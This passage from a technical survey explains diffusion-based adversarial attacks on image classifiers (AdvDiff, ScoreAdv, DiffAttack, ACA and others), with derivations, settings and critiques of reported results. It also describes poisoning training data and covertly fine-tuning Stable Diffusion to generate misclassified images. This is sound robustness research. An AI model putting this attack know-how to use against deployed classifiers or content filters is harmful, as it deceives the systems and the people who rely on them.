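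None of these search methods prevents drift by itself. Song tries to prevent it by adding an auxiliary classifier's term to the loss. A genetic algorithm could add the same term to its score without needing gradients, but neither evolutionary study tried this.

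## Steering a diffusion model's sampling with the classifier's gradient

A small change to a GAN's latent vector can produce an image of a different class. With a diffusion model, an attacker can instead change the unfinished image slightly at each sampling step, and the model's denoising then cleans up the image after each change. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) do this in *AdvDiff* by adapting classifier guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model generate images of a chosen class. They expected this method to produce fewer images whose true class had changed than a GAN search would.

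### From Bayes' rule to a guided step

Suppose a diffusion model can draw all kinds of images and we want it to draw class $y$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a partly denoised image $x_t$ given that class:

$$p(x_t \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x_t)\, p(x_t)}{p(y)}.$$

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the image. The term $p(y)$ does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

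The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which is approximately $-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)/\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$, so removing the predicted noise makes the image more probable. The other term is the gradient of a classifier that can classify noisy images.

To turn this into a sampling rule, look at one step. Without guidance, the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. With guidance, the density has to be proportional to that Gaussian times $p(y \mid x_{t-1})$. If the step is short, a straight line through $\mu$ with slope $g = \nabla \log p(y \mid \mu)$ is a fair approximation to $\log p(y \mid x_{t-1})$. Completing the square in the exponent then gives

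$$-\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + g^\top (x_{t-1} - \mu) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu - \sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

This is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$, so the guided sampler takes the ordinary step and adds the classifier's gradient times $\sigma_t^2$. In practice, people also multiply the gradient by a guidance scale $s$.

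Classifier-free guidance uses the same rule in reverse. Rearranging it gives

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla \log p(x_t),$$

so the difference between the noise predictions with and without the class label does the work of a classifier that nobody had to train. This suits an attacker well. The diffusion model can hold on to the intended class without help from a classifier that might share the target's mistakes, and the target's own gradient is free to push towards the wrong label.

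### AdvDiff's update

Write $y$ for the intended class, $y_a$ for the wrong label the attacker wants, and $p_f$ for the target classifier's probabilities. Each step of AdvDiff has two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t, y) + \sigma_t \eta, \qquad x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, h_t.$$

The first is an ordinary classifier-free step towards class $y$, with fresh noise $\eta$. The second adds a scaled copy of $h_t$, the gradient of the wrong label's log-probability, $\log p_f(y_a \mid x)$, at $x = x_{t-1}$. Neither network needs retraining. The whole procedure is:

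1. Draw random noise $x_T$.
2. For each $t$ from $T$ down to 1, compute the two noise predictions, combine them, and sample $x_{t-1}$ for class $y$.
3. Add the adversarial gradient, and start the next step from the result.
4. Classify the finished image $x_0$. If the label is $y_a$, save the image.
5. Move the initial noise in the direction that would have made the finished image more adversarial, $x_T \leftarrow x_T + \bar\sigma_T^2\, a\, \nabla_{x_0} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_0)$, and go back to step 2. Stop after $N$ rounds and return the last image saved.

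The scale $a$ plays the same role for the initial noise as $s$ does for the steps, and $\bar\sigma_T^2 = 1 - \bar\alpha_T$ is very close to 1.

Here is one step for a single pixel, with invented values that roughly match the middle of Ho's 1,000-step schedule. Let $\alpha_t = 0.99$, $\bar\alpha_t = 0.08$, $\sigma_t^2 = 0.01$ and $x_t = 0.40$. The network predicts noise of 0.30 with the class label and 0.20 without it. At a classifier-free weight of $\omega = 2$, the combined prediction is $2 \times 0.30 - 0.20 = 0.40$, so the mean is

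$$\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.99}}\left(0.40 - \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{0.92}} \times 0.40\right) \approx 0.398.$$

If the random draw is $\eta = -0.5$, the fresh noise adds $0.1 \times (-0.5) = -0.05$ and the pixel becomes 0.348. If the gradient of the wrong label's log-probability at this pixel is 6 and $s = 0.5$, the push is $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 6 = 0.03$, and the pixel ends at 0.378. The push is smaller than the noise, but pushes in a consistent direction add up over many steps because, unlike the noise, they don't keep changing direction.

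The factor $\sigma_t^2$ makes the guidance strongest while the image is mostly noise, which is when an ordinary classifier is least able to tell what the image shows. At the last step of that schedule, $\sigma_t^2$ is about 0.0001, so the same gradient would move the pixel by only 0.0003. If $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$, the last tenth of the steps holds about 1% of the total weight.

For ImageNet, Dai and colleagues switch to DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise and can skip steps. With no fresh noise, $\sigma_t$ is 0 and the rule above would add nothing. They put the gradient into the noise prediction instead:

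$$\hat\varepsilon_t = \tilde\varepsilon_t - s\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_t),$$

where $\tilde\varepsilon_t$ is the classifier-free prediction. This follows from adding $s$ times the classifier's gradient to the model's own term in the Bayes formula.

Three details matter when implementing the method from the paper. The DDIM algorithm omits $s$, although the derivation allows for it. In one formula, $w$ is the whole classifier-free weight, but in the algorithms it is that weight minus 1. The ImageNet generator is a latent diffusion model, which denoises a compressed version of the image, so a decoder must turn the result back into pixels before the classifier can process it. The formulas do not show this decoding.

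### Choosing the settings

Raising either scale fools the classifier more often but lowers image quality. Dai and colleagues use $s = 0.5$ and $a = 1.0$ on MNIST, and $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.5$ on ImageNet. At $s = 10$ the images fill with noisy textures, and at $a = 10$ they become noisy overall. The researchers describe the method as sensitive to both scales but fairly stable within a suitable range. That range depends on the diffusion model and the dataset, so a tester has to find it again for each new generator.

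Guidance should start late because the early images are too noisy for the classifier to classify reliably. In the AdvDiff ablation, guidance during the early steps had little effect. The appendix lists guidance ranges of (0, 0.5] for MNIST and (0, 0.2] for ImageNet, which most plausibly mean that guidance acts only in the last half of the steps on MNIST (250 of 500) and the last fifth on ImageNet (40 of 200).

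Starting the guidance late in sampling limits what the attack can change, because the layout and main shapes are already set and mostly fine detail remains. The guided image may therefore differ from the unguided one only by a faint perturbation, rather than being a new kind of picture that the classifier misreads.

Dai and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier to make guidance useful in the early sampling steps. The obvious candidate is one that can classify noisy images. But its errors would differ from the target's, and its gradient would lead to images the target misclassifies only if it were trained to reproduce the target's outputs, including the wrong ones.

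Estimating the finished image avoids the need for another classifier. Ho's forward formula mixes a clean image with noise, so if we know the noise we can solve for the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

This is Tweedie's formula. With a perfect noise predictor, $\hat x_0$ is the average of the clean images of class $y$ that could have led to $x_t$, weighted by their probability. For the pixel in the example above, $\hat x_0$ is $(0.40 - 0.959 \times 0.30)/0.283 \approx 0.40$. The attacker runs the classifier on $\hat x_0$ instead of $x_t$.

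The estimate is an average, so it is blurry early in sampling, when many different pictures are still possible. It is also more sensitive then to errors in the noise prediction, because the formula multiplies them by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. This factor is 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is one half but about 160 at the noisiest step of Ho's schedule. If pixels run from −1 to 1, a prediction error of 0.01 at that step shifts the estimate by 1.6, most of the way from black to white. Tweedie's formula therefore lets guidance start earlier, though not at the very beginning.

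The gradient can be taken with respect to $x_t$ or $\hat x_0$. Using $x_t$ follows the derivation more closely, but it requires a backward pass through the diffusion network at every guided step. Taking the gradient with respect to $\hat x_0$ and adding it directly to the noisy image takes less computation but is cruder. AdvDiff's rule needs neither method because it applies the classifier directly to the noisy image.

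For restarts, Dai and colleagues use $N = 5$ rounds on ImageNet. More rounds raise the success rate against an accurate classifier but disturb the initial noise and lower the image quality. They recommend a small $N$ because guidance alone often succeeds. Papers should report $N$ with any success rate, because every round is another attempt. If each round succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, five rounds would produce at least one success 99% of the time.

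### What AdvDiff achieved

AdvDiff's attack success rate against ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 99.8%, compared with 96.8% for Song's search run on BigGAN, a large GAN. Against LeNet on MNIST, the rates were 94.2% for AdvDiff and 88.5% for Song's search. Nobody confirmed that the images counted in these rates matched their intended labels. Automated quality scores mostly favoured AdvDiff.

In a small user study, Dai and colleagues showed 20 participants 50 MNIST images from AdvDiff and 50 from a GAN, and asked which ones had flipped labels. Participants marked AdvDiff images as flipped in 102 of 1,000 judgements, compared with 425 of 1,000 for the GAN images. This is a large improvement, but it is still about one judgement in ten on the easiest dataset in the field, while Dai and colleagues write that AdvDiff barely produces flipped labels.

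The AdvDiff paper reports a generation time of 9.2 seconds on ImageNet, slightly faster than the 11.2 seconds for the BigGAN search, but its limitations section says that diffusion attacks are slower than GAN attacks. The paper does not name the hardware or state whether the 9.2 seconds cover all five rounds, so the figure is of little use for planning a test. Counting operations is safer. Five rounds of 200 steps require 1,000 denoising steps, each with two noise predictions, plus a classifier gradient at every guided step.

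### How much the theory supports

Dai and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for adding gradients without theoretical support, and they present their derivation as an advantage over those attacks. The derivation explains where the update comes from, but it relies on several approximations, and some of them are poor.

For a start, Bayes' rule calls for the probability that the classifier will answer $y_a$ once the image is finished. For a noisy image, that is an average over everything the image might become:

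$$p(y_a \mid x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_f(y_a \mid x_0) \mid x_t\,\right].$$

AdvDiff uses $p_f(y_a \mid x_t)$, the probability the classifier assigns to the target class $y_a$ when given the noisy image $x_t$. Exact guidance would instead average the classifier's probability for $y_a$ over the clean images that $x_t$ could become. The two values agree in the last sampling steps but can be completely different earlier. Ordinary classifier guidance deals with this by training its classifier on noisy images. Using Tweedie's formula to estimate the average clean image, then classifying that estimate, also comes closer to the exact value, but it is not the same as averaging the classifier's outputs over the possible clean images.

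AdvDiff also applies two conditions at once, the intended class $y$ and the wrong label $y_a$. The correct second term is therefore $p(y_a \mid x_t, y)$, the probability that the classifier answers $y_a$ given that the finished image will show class $y$. Suppose a half-finished digit could still become a 3 or an 8. The classifier might have a 40% chance of calling the finished digit an 8, because it may actually be an 8. If we know the digit will be a 3, that chance might be only 1%. The attack should raise the 1%, but AdvDiff's gradient can raise the 40% instead, most easily by drawing an 8. GAN searches drift towards the wrong class in the same way, and only the classifier-free step counteracts this in AdvDiff.

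Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, where they attacked game-playing and driving agents by altering the images the agents receive. They show that the two kinds of guidance can be combined in their setting because each depends only on its own condition, and they state that this is not true in general.

Using a guidance scale $s \ne 1$ also departs from the theory. Multiplying the gradient by $s$ amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power $s$ at every noise level. If we included that power in the desired distribution of finished images and then added noise to those images in the usual way, we would not get the intermediate distributions that the guided sampler targets. The guided steps therefore do not reverse any forward diffusion that starts from the desired images, even if every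 other term is exact. Classifier-free guidance with $\omega > 1$ has the same flaw and still makes good pictures, so this need not ruin an attack.

The rule for adjusting the initial noise has the weakest support. Its proof uses a linear approximation between $x_0$ and $x_T$ as if they were close together, but $x_T$ is almost pure noise. Also, fixing $x_0$ fixes the classifier's prediction, so knowing $x_T$ adds no information about it. The ratio of probabilities in the proof therefore equals 1, and Bayes' rule gives no reason to change the noise. The adjustment is a heuristic, though it may still help in practice.

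AdvDiff has a principled starting point, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished image shows the intended class. Whether it works better than cruder gradient injection has to be tested experimentally.

### AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv

*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the cruder form of injection, perturbing the predicted image at each step with projected gradient descent to move it towards an error of the target classifier. To protect the main object, it uses class activation mapping to estimate how much each region contributed to a classifier's answer, then keeps the regions that matter most and perturbs the others. It can start from noise or from a reference photograph. The paper reports success rates near 100%, even against the most robust models on a public leaderboard. It also reports perturbations about a sixth of the size of those from the earlier GA-attack, on a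 learned measure of visual difference, and an FID between a third and a half of GA-attack's.

One plausible reason why PGD injection would damage images more than AdvDiff's gradient is that a common form of PGD moves every pixel by a fixed amount, however small the gradient is. AdvDiff's gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds. The derivative of $\log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ with respect to the raw score of $y_a$, before softmax, is $1 - p_f(y_a \mid x)$, which falls from 0.99 at a probability of 1% to 0.01 at 99%. Dai and colleagues add that denoising removes much of the injected noise, which forces PGD attacks to use larger steps.

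AdvDiff's untargeted version, which accepts any wrong answer, loses this advantage. It pushes along $-\nabla \log p_f(y \mid x)$, away from the intended class, whereas Bayes' rule gives the gradient of $\log(1 - p_f(y \mid x))$. When the classifier assigns the intended class a probability of only 1%, the attack has already worked, and the correct gradient with respect to that class's raw score is −0.01. AdvDiff's is −0.99, so it keeps pushing at almost full strength. That fits the paper's finding that the untargeted version made worse images, although it transferred far better to other classifiers.

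In the AdvDiff experiments, AdvDiffuser fooled ResNet-50 95.4% of the time and took 38.6 seconds, about four times as long as AdvDiff. Dai and colleagues implemented AdvDiffuser themselves, so the time may reflect their code as much as the method.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, combine ideas from both. Their adversarial step is the same formula as AdvDiff's, and they also repeat the sampling with adjusted noise. The addition is an optional reference photograph, which works through a mask:

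1. Take the internal activation maps that the target classifier produces for the photograph, enlarge each one to the size of the image, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the photograph by each map and record the classifier's score for the true class. Maps that preserve a high score get a large weight.
3. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero. The result is the mask $m$.
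4. At every sampling step, add noise to the photograph to match the current noise level and blend it in: $x_{t-1} = \tilde x_{t-1} \odot (1 - m) + x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1} \odot m$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Where the mask is 1, the photograph replaces the generated image, so the attack can change only the rest of the picture. The mask comes from the classifier under attack, which is a weakness. If that classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the mask will protect the water and let the attack change the boat.

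They use 1,000 sampling steps, three rounds, and scales of 0.3 for the steps and 0.8 for the initial noise. In their ablations, as in AdvDiff's, more guided steps, more rounds and a larger step scale raise the success rate but eventually lower the quality. The scale for the initial noise matters less. For attacks on face recognition, they first estimate the clean image, because the target model was trained on clean images. The same argument applies to classifiers, but their classification attack uses the noisy image. Their printed formula for the estimate pairs the noise level of step $t$ with the image from step $t-1$, an error that implementers should correct.

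Against ResNet-50, Huang and Tang report success rates of 97.6% for ScoreAdv, 92.1% for AdvDiff and 91.4% for AdvDiffuser. ScoreAdv also beat AdvDiff on two of three other white-box targets, but lost on ViT-B, a transformer network, by 88.7% to 90.1%. I would not read much into the 5.5-point gap between ScoreAdv and AdvDiff on ResNet-50, because AdvDiff's own paper reports 99.8% against that network, 7.7 points higher than Huang and Tang's figure for the same method.

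The image-quality comparison does not include AdvDiff. ScoreAdv's FID was 44.9, almost the same as AdvDiffuser's 45.4. Three of the four quality measures compare each image with an original, and the tests used 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, so the results probably apply more to edited photographs than to images generated from scratch.

*SD-NAE* (2023) uses the gradient to adjust the numerical representation of the class word in the text prompt, such as "cat", instead of changing the sampling steps. A penalty keeps the representation near its original value. This resembles Song's latent search with a soft bound, but the search is over a word's representation. In *DiffAdvMAP*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) argue that each existing diffusion attack suits only particular attack conditions, and they propose a more flexible framework.

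### Training the generator on adversarial images

All of these attacks leave the diffusion model's weights unchanged. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey that covers eighteen papers on attacking image classifiers, puts attacks that train the generator in a separate category. In those attacks, as with AT-GAN, the attacker trains the generator once and then samples from it in the ordinary way.

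In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) ran PGD on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, changing each by a Euclidean distance of at most 2, and fooled a LeNet-style classifier on 51,918 of them. They then trained a diffusion model on those altered digits with their original labels. The classifier misclassified 93.6% of 1,000 new images from this model. As a baseline, it disagreed with the requested label on only 0.5% of images from a model trained on clean digits.

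For each class, the classifier also gave the new digits much the same wrong labels as the altered training digits. The diffusion model seems to have learned to generate digits that already contain the perturbation. Beerens and colleagues report no human check of the labels, so 93.6% is a misclassification rate, not a confirmed rate of adversarial examples.

They also mixed clean and altered digits in different ratios, and the classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the altered share. Someone who can tamper with part of a training set could therefore cause a model that other people build and use to generate a similar share of misleading images.

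Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, fine-tune Stable Diffusion. They run 20 sampling steps, estimate the clean image at each of the last 10, and change the weights to raise the classifier's error on those estimates. After each update, they pull the weights back if they move too far from the originals, which preserves image quality and makes the tampering harder to notice.

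The results vary widely between classes, although the abstract describes a high rate of misclassification. Accuracy on generated pictures of tench, a fish, fell from 90% to 3%, and on English springer spaniels from 98% to 28%, but on French horns it fell only from 100% to 98%. In seven of the ten classes the drop was under 20 percentage points. Baseline accuracy also matters, since the classifier recognised only 42% of the cassette players generated without the attack.

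## Starting from a photograph instead of from noise

A tester can start with a photograph whose label is already known, convert it into the latent form that a diffusion model works on, change that latent, and turn the result back into a picture. Most of the methods below start their search from the photograph. AdvDiffuser and ScoreAdv can also use a photograph, but mainly to protect parts of the image during guided sampling.

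### Running the sampler backwards

To edit a photograph this way, the tester needs a latent that decodes to it. DDIM makes this possible because it adds no random noise during sampling, so a given latent always leads to the same picture. In Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, each step estimates the clean latent $\hat z_0$ with the formula given earlier for $\hat x_0$, then mixes the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level:

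$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\, \hat z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_{t-1}}\, \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t).$$

Let $r_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ be the ratio of noise to signal at step $t$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - (r_t - r_{t-1})\, \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t).$$

Going backwards looks like a matter of moving the last term to the other side. But that term is the noise prediction at $z_t$, the latent we are trying to find. DDIM inversion substitutes the prediction at the latent we already have:

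$$\frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} \approx \frac{z_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} + (r_t - r_{t-1})\, \varepsilon_\theta(z_{t-1}, t).$$

Some versions give the network the step number $t-1$ here. The whole procedure is:

1. Compress the photograph with the diffusion model's encoder to get $z_0$.
2. Predict the noise in the current latent and use the last formula to move up one noise level.
3. Repeat until the latent reaches the chosen depth, which may be well short of pure noise.
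4. Run the ordinary sampler back down and check that it reproduces the photograph.

For example, suppose a single latent number has the value $z_{t-1} = 0.40$, with $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.80$ and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, so that $r$ rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If the network predicts noise of 0.20, inversion gives $z_t = 0.8 \times (0.447 + 0.25 \times 0.20) \approx 0.398$. When the sampler reverses this step, the network receives $z_t$ and might predict 0.24. The sampler then returns 0.391 rather than the original 0.40.

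*FreeInv* (2025) traces the reconstruction error to this mismatch between predictions and finds that it accumulates over the steps. Smaller steps reduce the error because they make neighbouring latents more alike. Classifier-free guidance increases it. At Stable Diffusion's default weight of 7.5, the combined prediction is 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction without it, so errors of 0.01 in opposite directions would add up to 0.14.

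A common correction is to invert the photograph at a guidance weight of 1, then sample at 7.5. At each sampling step, the method adjusts the numerical representation of the empty prompt until the sampler retraces the inverted path. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*. On average, ten classifiers misclassified 7.4% of the reconstructions and 6.8% of the originals, so inversion alone causes few errors.

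### DiffAttack

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, invert a photograph for only 5 of 20 sampling steps. They then adjust the latent for 30 iterations to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}.$$

The first term is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true label, so it falls as the classifier loses confidence in that label. The other two use attention maps from inside Stable Diffusion.

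A cross-attention map measures how strongly each part of the picture is linked to a word in the prompt, here the class name. In a photograph of a dog, the map for "dog" is strongest over the animal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}$ is the variance of this map, averaged over the sampling steps, so reducing it spreads the attention more evenly across the picture. Chen and colleagues treat Stable Diffusion as a second recogniser and expect an image that confuses it to fool other classifiers too.

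A self-attention map measures how the parts of the picture relate to each other. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}$ is the squared distance between the maps for the edited latent and those for an untouched copy. Penalizing this distance helps preserve the layout.

The cross-attention term could make the label wrong, because if Stable Diffusion can no longer locate the dog, people may have trouble seeing it too. The self-attention term preserves structure but does not measure whether the object is still recognizable as a dog. The benefit of the cross-attention term was also small. Adding it in an ablation lowered the average accuracy of other classifiers from 66.5% to 65.4%.

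DiffAttack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 photographs from 92.7% to 3.7%. FID rose from 57.8 for the unmodified photographs to 62.6. Inversion depth affected image quality much more than the attention controls. In an ablation against another classifier, FID was 97.9 with 10 inversion steps and 66.7 with 5. The remaining measures to preserve structure lowered it further to 62.3. Deeper inversion gives the attack more freedom to alter the image but also lets it disturb the main shapes.

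### ACA

ACA, short for Adversarial Content Attack, is the method that Chen, Li and colleagues built on their corrected inversion. It inverts the photograph through all 50 sampling steps and adds a change $\delta$ to the resulting noise $z_T$. Its inventors describe this as moving along a manifold of natural images, meaning the set of pictures that the diffusion model can produce. The objective is

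$$\max_\delta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} - 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mse}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the classifier's error on the true label and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mse}}$ is the mean squared difference from the original. An automatic captioning model writes the prompt.

The gradient with respect to $z_T$ has to pass through 50 runs of the diffusion network, and storing all of them takes too much memory. ACA instead uses a "skip gradient", which replaces the whole chain of derivatives with the constant $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, about 14.58. The formula for the clean latent $z_0$ subtracts a multiple of the noise $\varepsilon$ from $z_T$ and divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, so this constant would be the derivative of $z_0$ with respect to $z_T$ if $\varepsilon$ were fixed. The approximation is crude because, in the real sampler,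 $\varepsilon$ is a network's prediction and changes with the latent.

The value 14.58 also has no effect on the attack. ACA divides each gradient by its total size, adds it to a running sum and uses only the signs of that sum, so any positive constant cancels. In effect, ACA computes the gradient at the finished latent and applies it position by position to the starting noise. This assumes that changing one position in the starting noise moves the same position in the finished latent in the same direction.

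After ACA altered the photographs, ResNet-50 misclassified 88.3% of them. That figure includes photographs it had already misclassified before the attack, which made up 7.0% of the originals. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the classifier to label the original correctly. If all of that 7.0% remained misclassified, ACA's success rate on the other photographs would be about 87.4%. ACA took about 125 seconds per image.

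In *SCA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise the skip gradient and instead estimate the effect of $z_T$ by sampling random displacements and measuring how the output changes. Their attack fooled ViT-B on 89.0% of images with this estimate and on 59.6% with the skip gradient. But SCA uses only 10 to 20 steps, and they note that fewer steps magnify the skip gradient's error. ACA, using the skip gradient with 50 steps, fooled the same classifier on 87.7% of images.

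SCA also replaces DDIM inversion. It adds separate random noise to the photograph at every noise level, then solves for the noise term that would make the sampler step from each noisy version to the next. It stores these terms, which reproduce the photograph without the DDIM approximation, and keeps them fixed while the attack changes $z_T$. The attack takes about 10 seconds per image.

A simpler option is to drop the diffusion steps. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, optimises the compressed latent directly and decodes it.

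### AdvPP

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an attack as sampling from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_a)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}).$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ gives higher probability to images that the classifier assigns the wrong label $y_a$. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ gives higher probability to images close to the original photograph $x_{\text{ori}}$. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is a Gaussian centred on the photograph, combining the two gives an ordinary attack with a penalty on squared pixel distance. AdvPP replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion model fine-tuned on that one photograph, so that "close" means similar in content. Sampling starts from noise and the fine-tuned model makes the results resemble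 the photograph, so AdvPP needs no inversion.

For ImageNet, $p_{\text{vic}}$ is proportional to the classifier's probability for $y_a$ raised to a power $c$. The sampler spreads this factor over the $T$ denoising steps and draws from

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu + \tfrac{c}{T}\,\Sigma\, g,\ \Sigma\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the diffusion model's mean and variance and $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $y_a$, computed on the estimated clean image. This has the same form as AdvDiff's guided step, with $c/T$ as the scale.

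Multiplying the distributions helps preserve the original content but doesn't guarantee it. With $c = 5$, an image to which the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 for $y_a$ is $9^5$, or about 59,000, times more probable under $p_{\text{vic}}$ than one assigned 0.1. The sampler is therefore more likely to produce the first image even if it is 1,000 times less probable than the second under the distribution fitted to the photograph.

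Zhang and colleagues point out a related problem with adversarially trained classifiers. Samples from such a classifier's victim distribution show clear digits of the target class, so the attack tends to draw a digit of that class. For MNIST, they switch to a loss that reaches zero once $y_a$ has the highest score, which stops the attack from pushing the image further toward that class.

In the ImageNet test, which accepted any wrong label, AdvPP fooled ResNet-50 on 84.5% of 1,000 photographs at $c = 5$ and 91.3% at $c = 20$. Nobody labelled these images, but five annotators labelled the results of the MNIST test and recognised the original digit in 92.6% of them. The MNIST test used a different kind of generative model as the distance distribution, trained on shifted, rotated and distorted copies of each digit. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the settings to keep about 90% of the results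 recognisable, so the 92.6% partly reflects that choice. The classifier misclassified every digit in the results because the procedure discarded failures. The main practical drawback is that every new photograph needs its own training run.

### A latent limit does not bound the picture

ACA keeps every number in $\delta$ within 0.1 of zero. Unlike the pixel budgets of older attacks, this limit applies before 50 denoising steps and a decoder. If each step could stretch a difference between two latents by 10%, the 50 steps together could stretch it by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. Turning the latent limit into a pixel limit would require a proven bound on this stretching, which the ACA paper doesn't give.

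The pixel changes can be large. Pan and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 decibels between ACA's images and the originals. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is $10 \log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared difference, so 11.0 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 0.28 per value, nine times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. For SCA's images, made with the same latent limit of 0.1, they measured 20.6 decibels, or a typical change of about 0.09.

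The limit also isn't defined by what people see. In one image edited by ACA, a woman sitting in a sled disappeared. Such an image could keep the label "sled" and still count as an unrestricted adversarial example under Song's definition, although it fails the stricter requirement in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) that the edit preserve the meaning of the original. If the sled had disappeared, the label would no longer be correct. ACA's inventors acknowledge that the main subject sometimes changes and suggest inaccurate captions as a cause. A tester therefore still has to ask people what each edited image shows.

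### Choosing between editing and generating

Collins and colleagues tested both approaches with full access to the classifier. For generation from noise, they used AdvDiff's kind of guidance with Stable Diffusion. The figures are percentages of images misclassified, with no human check of the labels:

| Classifier | Unmodified photographs | DiffAttack | ACA | Guidance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
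| ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 92.5 | 78.8 | 99.6–99.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.6 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 99.6–99.9 |
| ViT-H | 10.9 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 92.6–98.7 |

The ranges cover two ways of choosing the wrong label. Generation from noise fooled every classifier more often than editing did, which makes sense because a generator can abandon an unpromising scene, while an edit has to work with the photograph it was given. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes staying visually consistent with the original and fooling the classifier as conflicting aims. But false successes may explain some of the gap, because the table counts images as successes even when the generator drew the wrong class or the edit changed the subject.

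Editing a photograph gives the tester a better-controlled experiment. The tester can start with photographs that the classifier gets right, measure how much each one changed, and compare the two versions to see what may have caused the error. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, viewers noticed the changes made by all three diffusion attacks tested. Editing also covers a narrower range of scenes, because the search stays close to the starting photographs. If every boat in the starting set is on water, editing is unlikely to reveal how the classifier handles a boat on a trailer.

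Editing is the natural choice for questions about particular photographs, such as whether an attacker could alter a given set of product pictures to get past a filter. Generating images from scratch is better for finding errors on scenes that nobody thought to photograph.

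## Producing errors that lie in the visible content

A tester learns something new from a generated scene only if its visible content causes the error. Collins and colleagues argue that adversarial guidance often does not meet this condition, because gradients from an ordinary classifier tend to produce the image that the diffusion model would have made without guidance, plus a perturbation too small to see.

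They think this happens because misclassified images often lie imperceptibly close to ordinary ones. During sampling, the diffusion model pulls the image towards realistic pictures while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the wrong label. A realistic picture with a faint perturbation satisfies both. Ordinary classifier guidance largely avoids this because its classifier, unlike an off-the-shelf target classifier, is trained on noisy images and responds less to faint patterns.

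An image of this kind is still an unrestricted adversarial example under Song's definition, but it exposes the same weakness as PGD on a photograph, and PGD is much faster. Collins and colleagues timed PGD at 0.3 seconds per image and plain adversarial guidance at 13.5 seconds.

### Checking for a hidden perturbation

The obvious check is to generate the image again from the same starting noise with guidance switched off, then compare the two. Researchers often use two similarity measures for this. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network and measures the distance between their internal features, so identical images score 0. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $m$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

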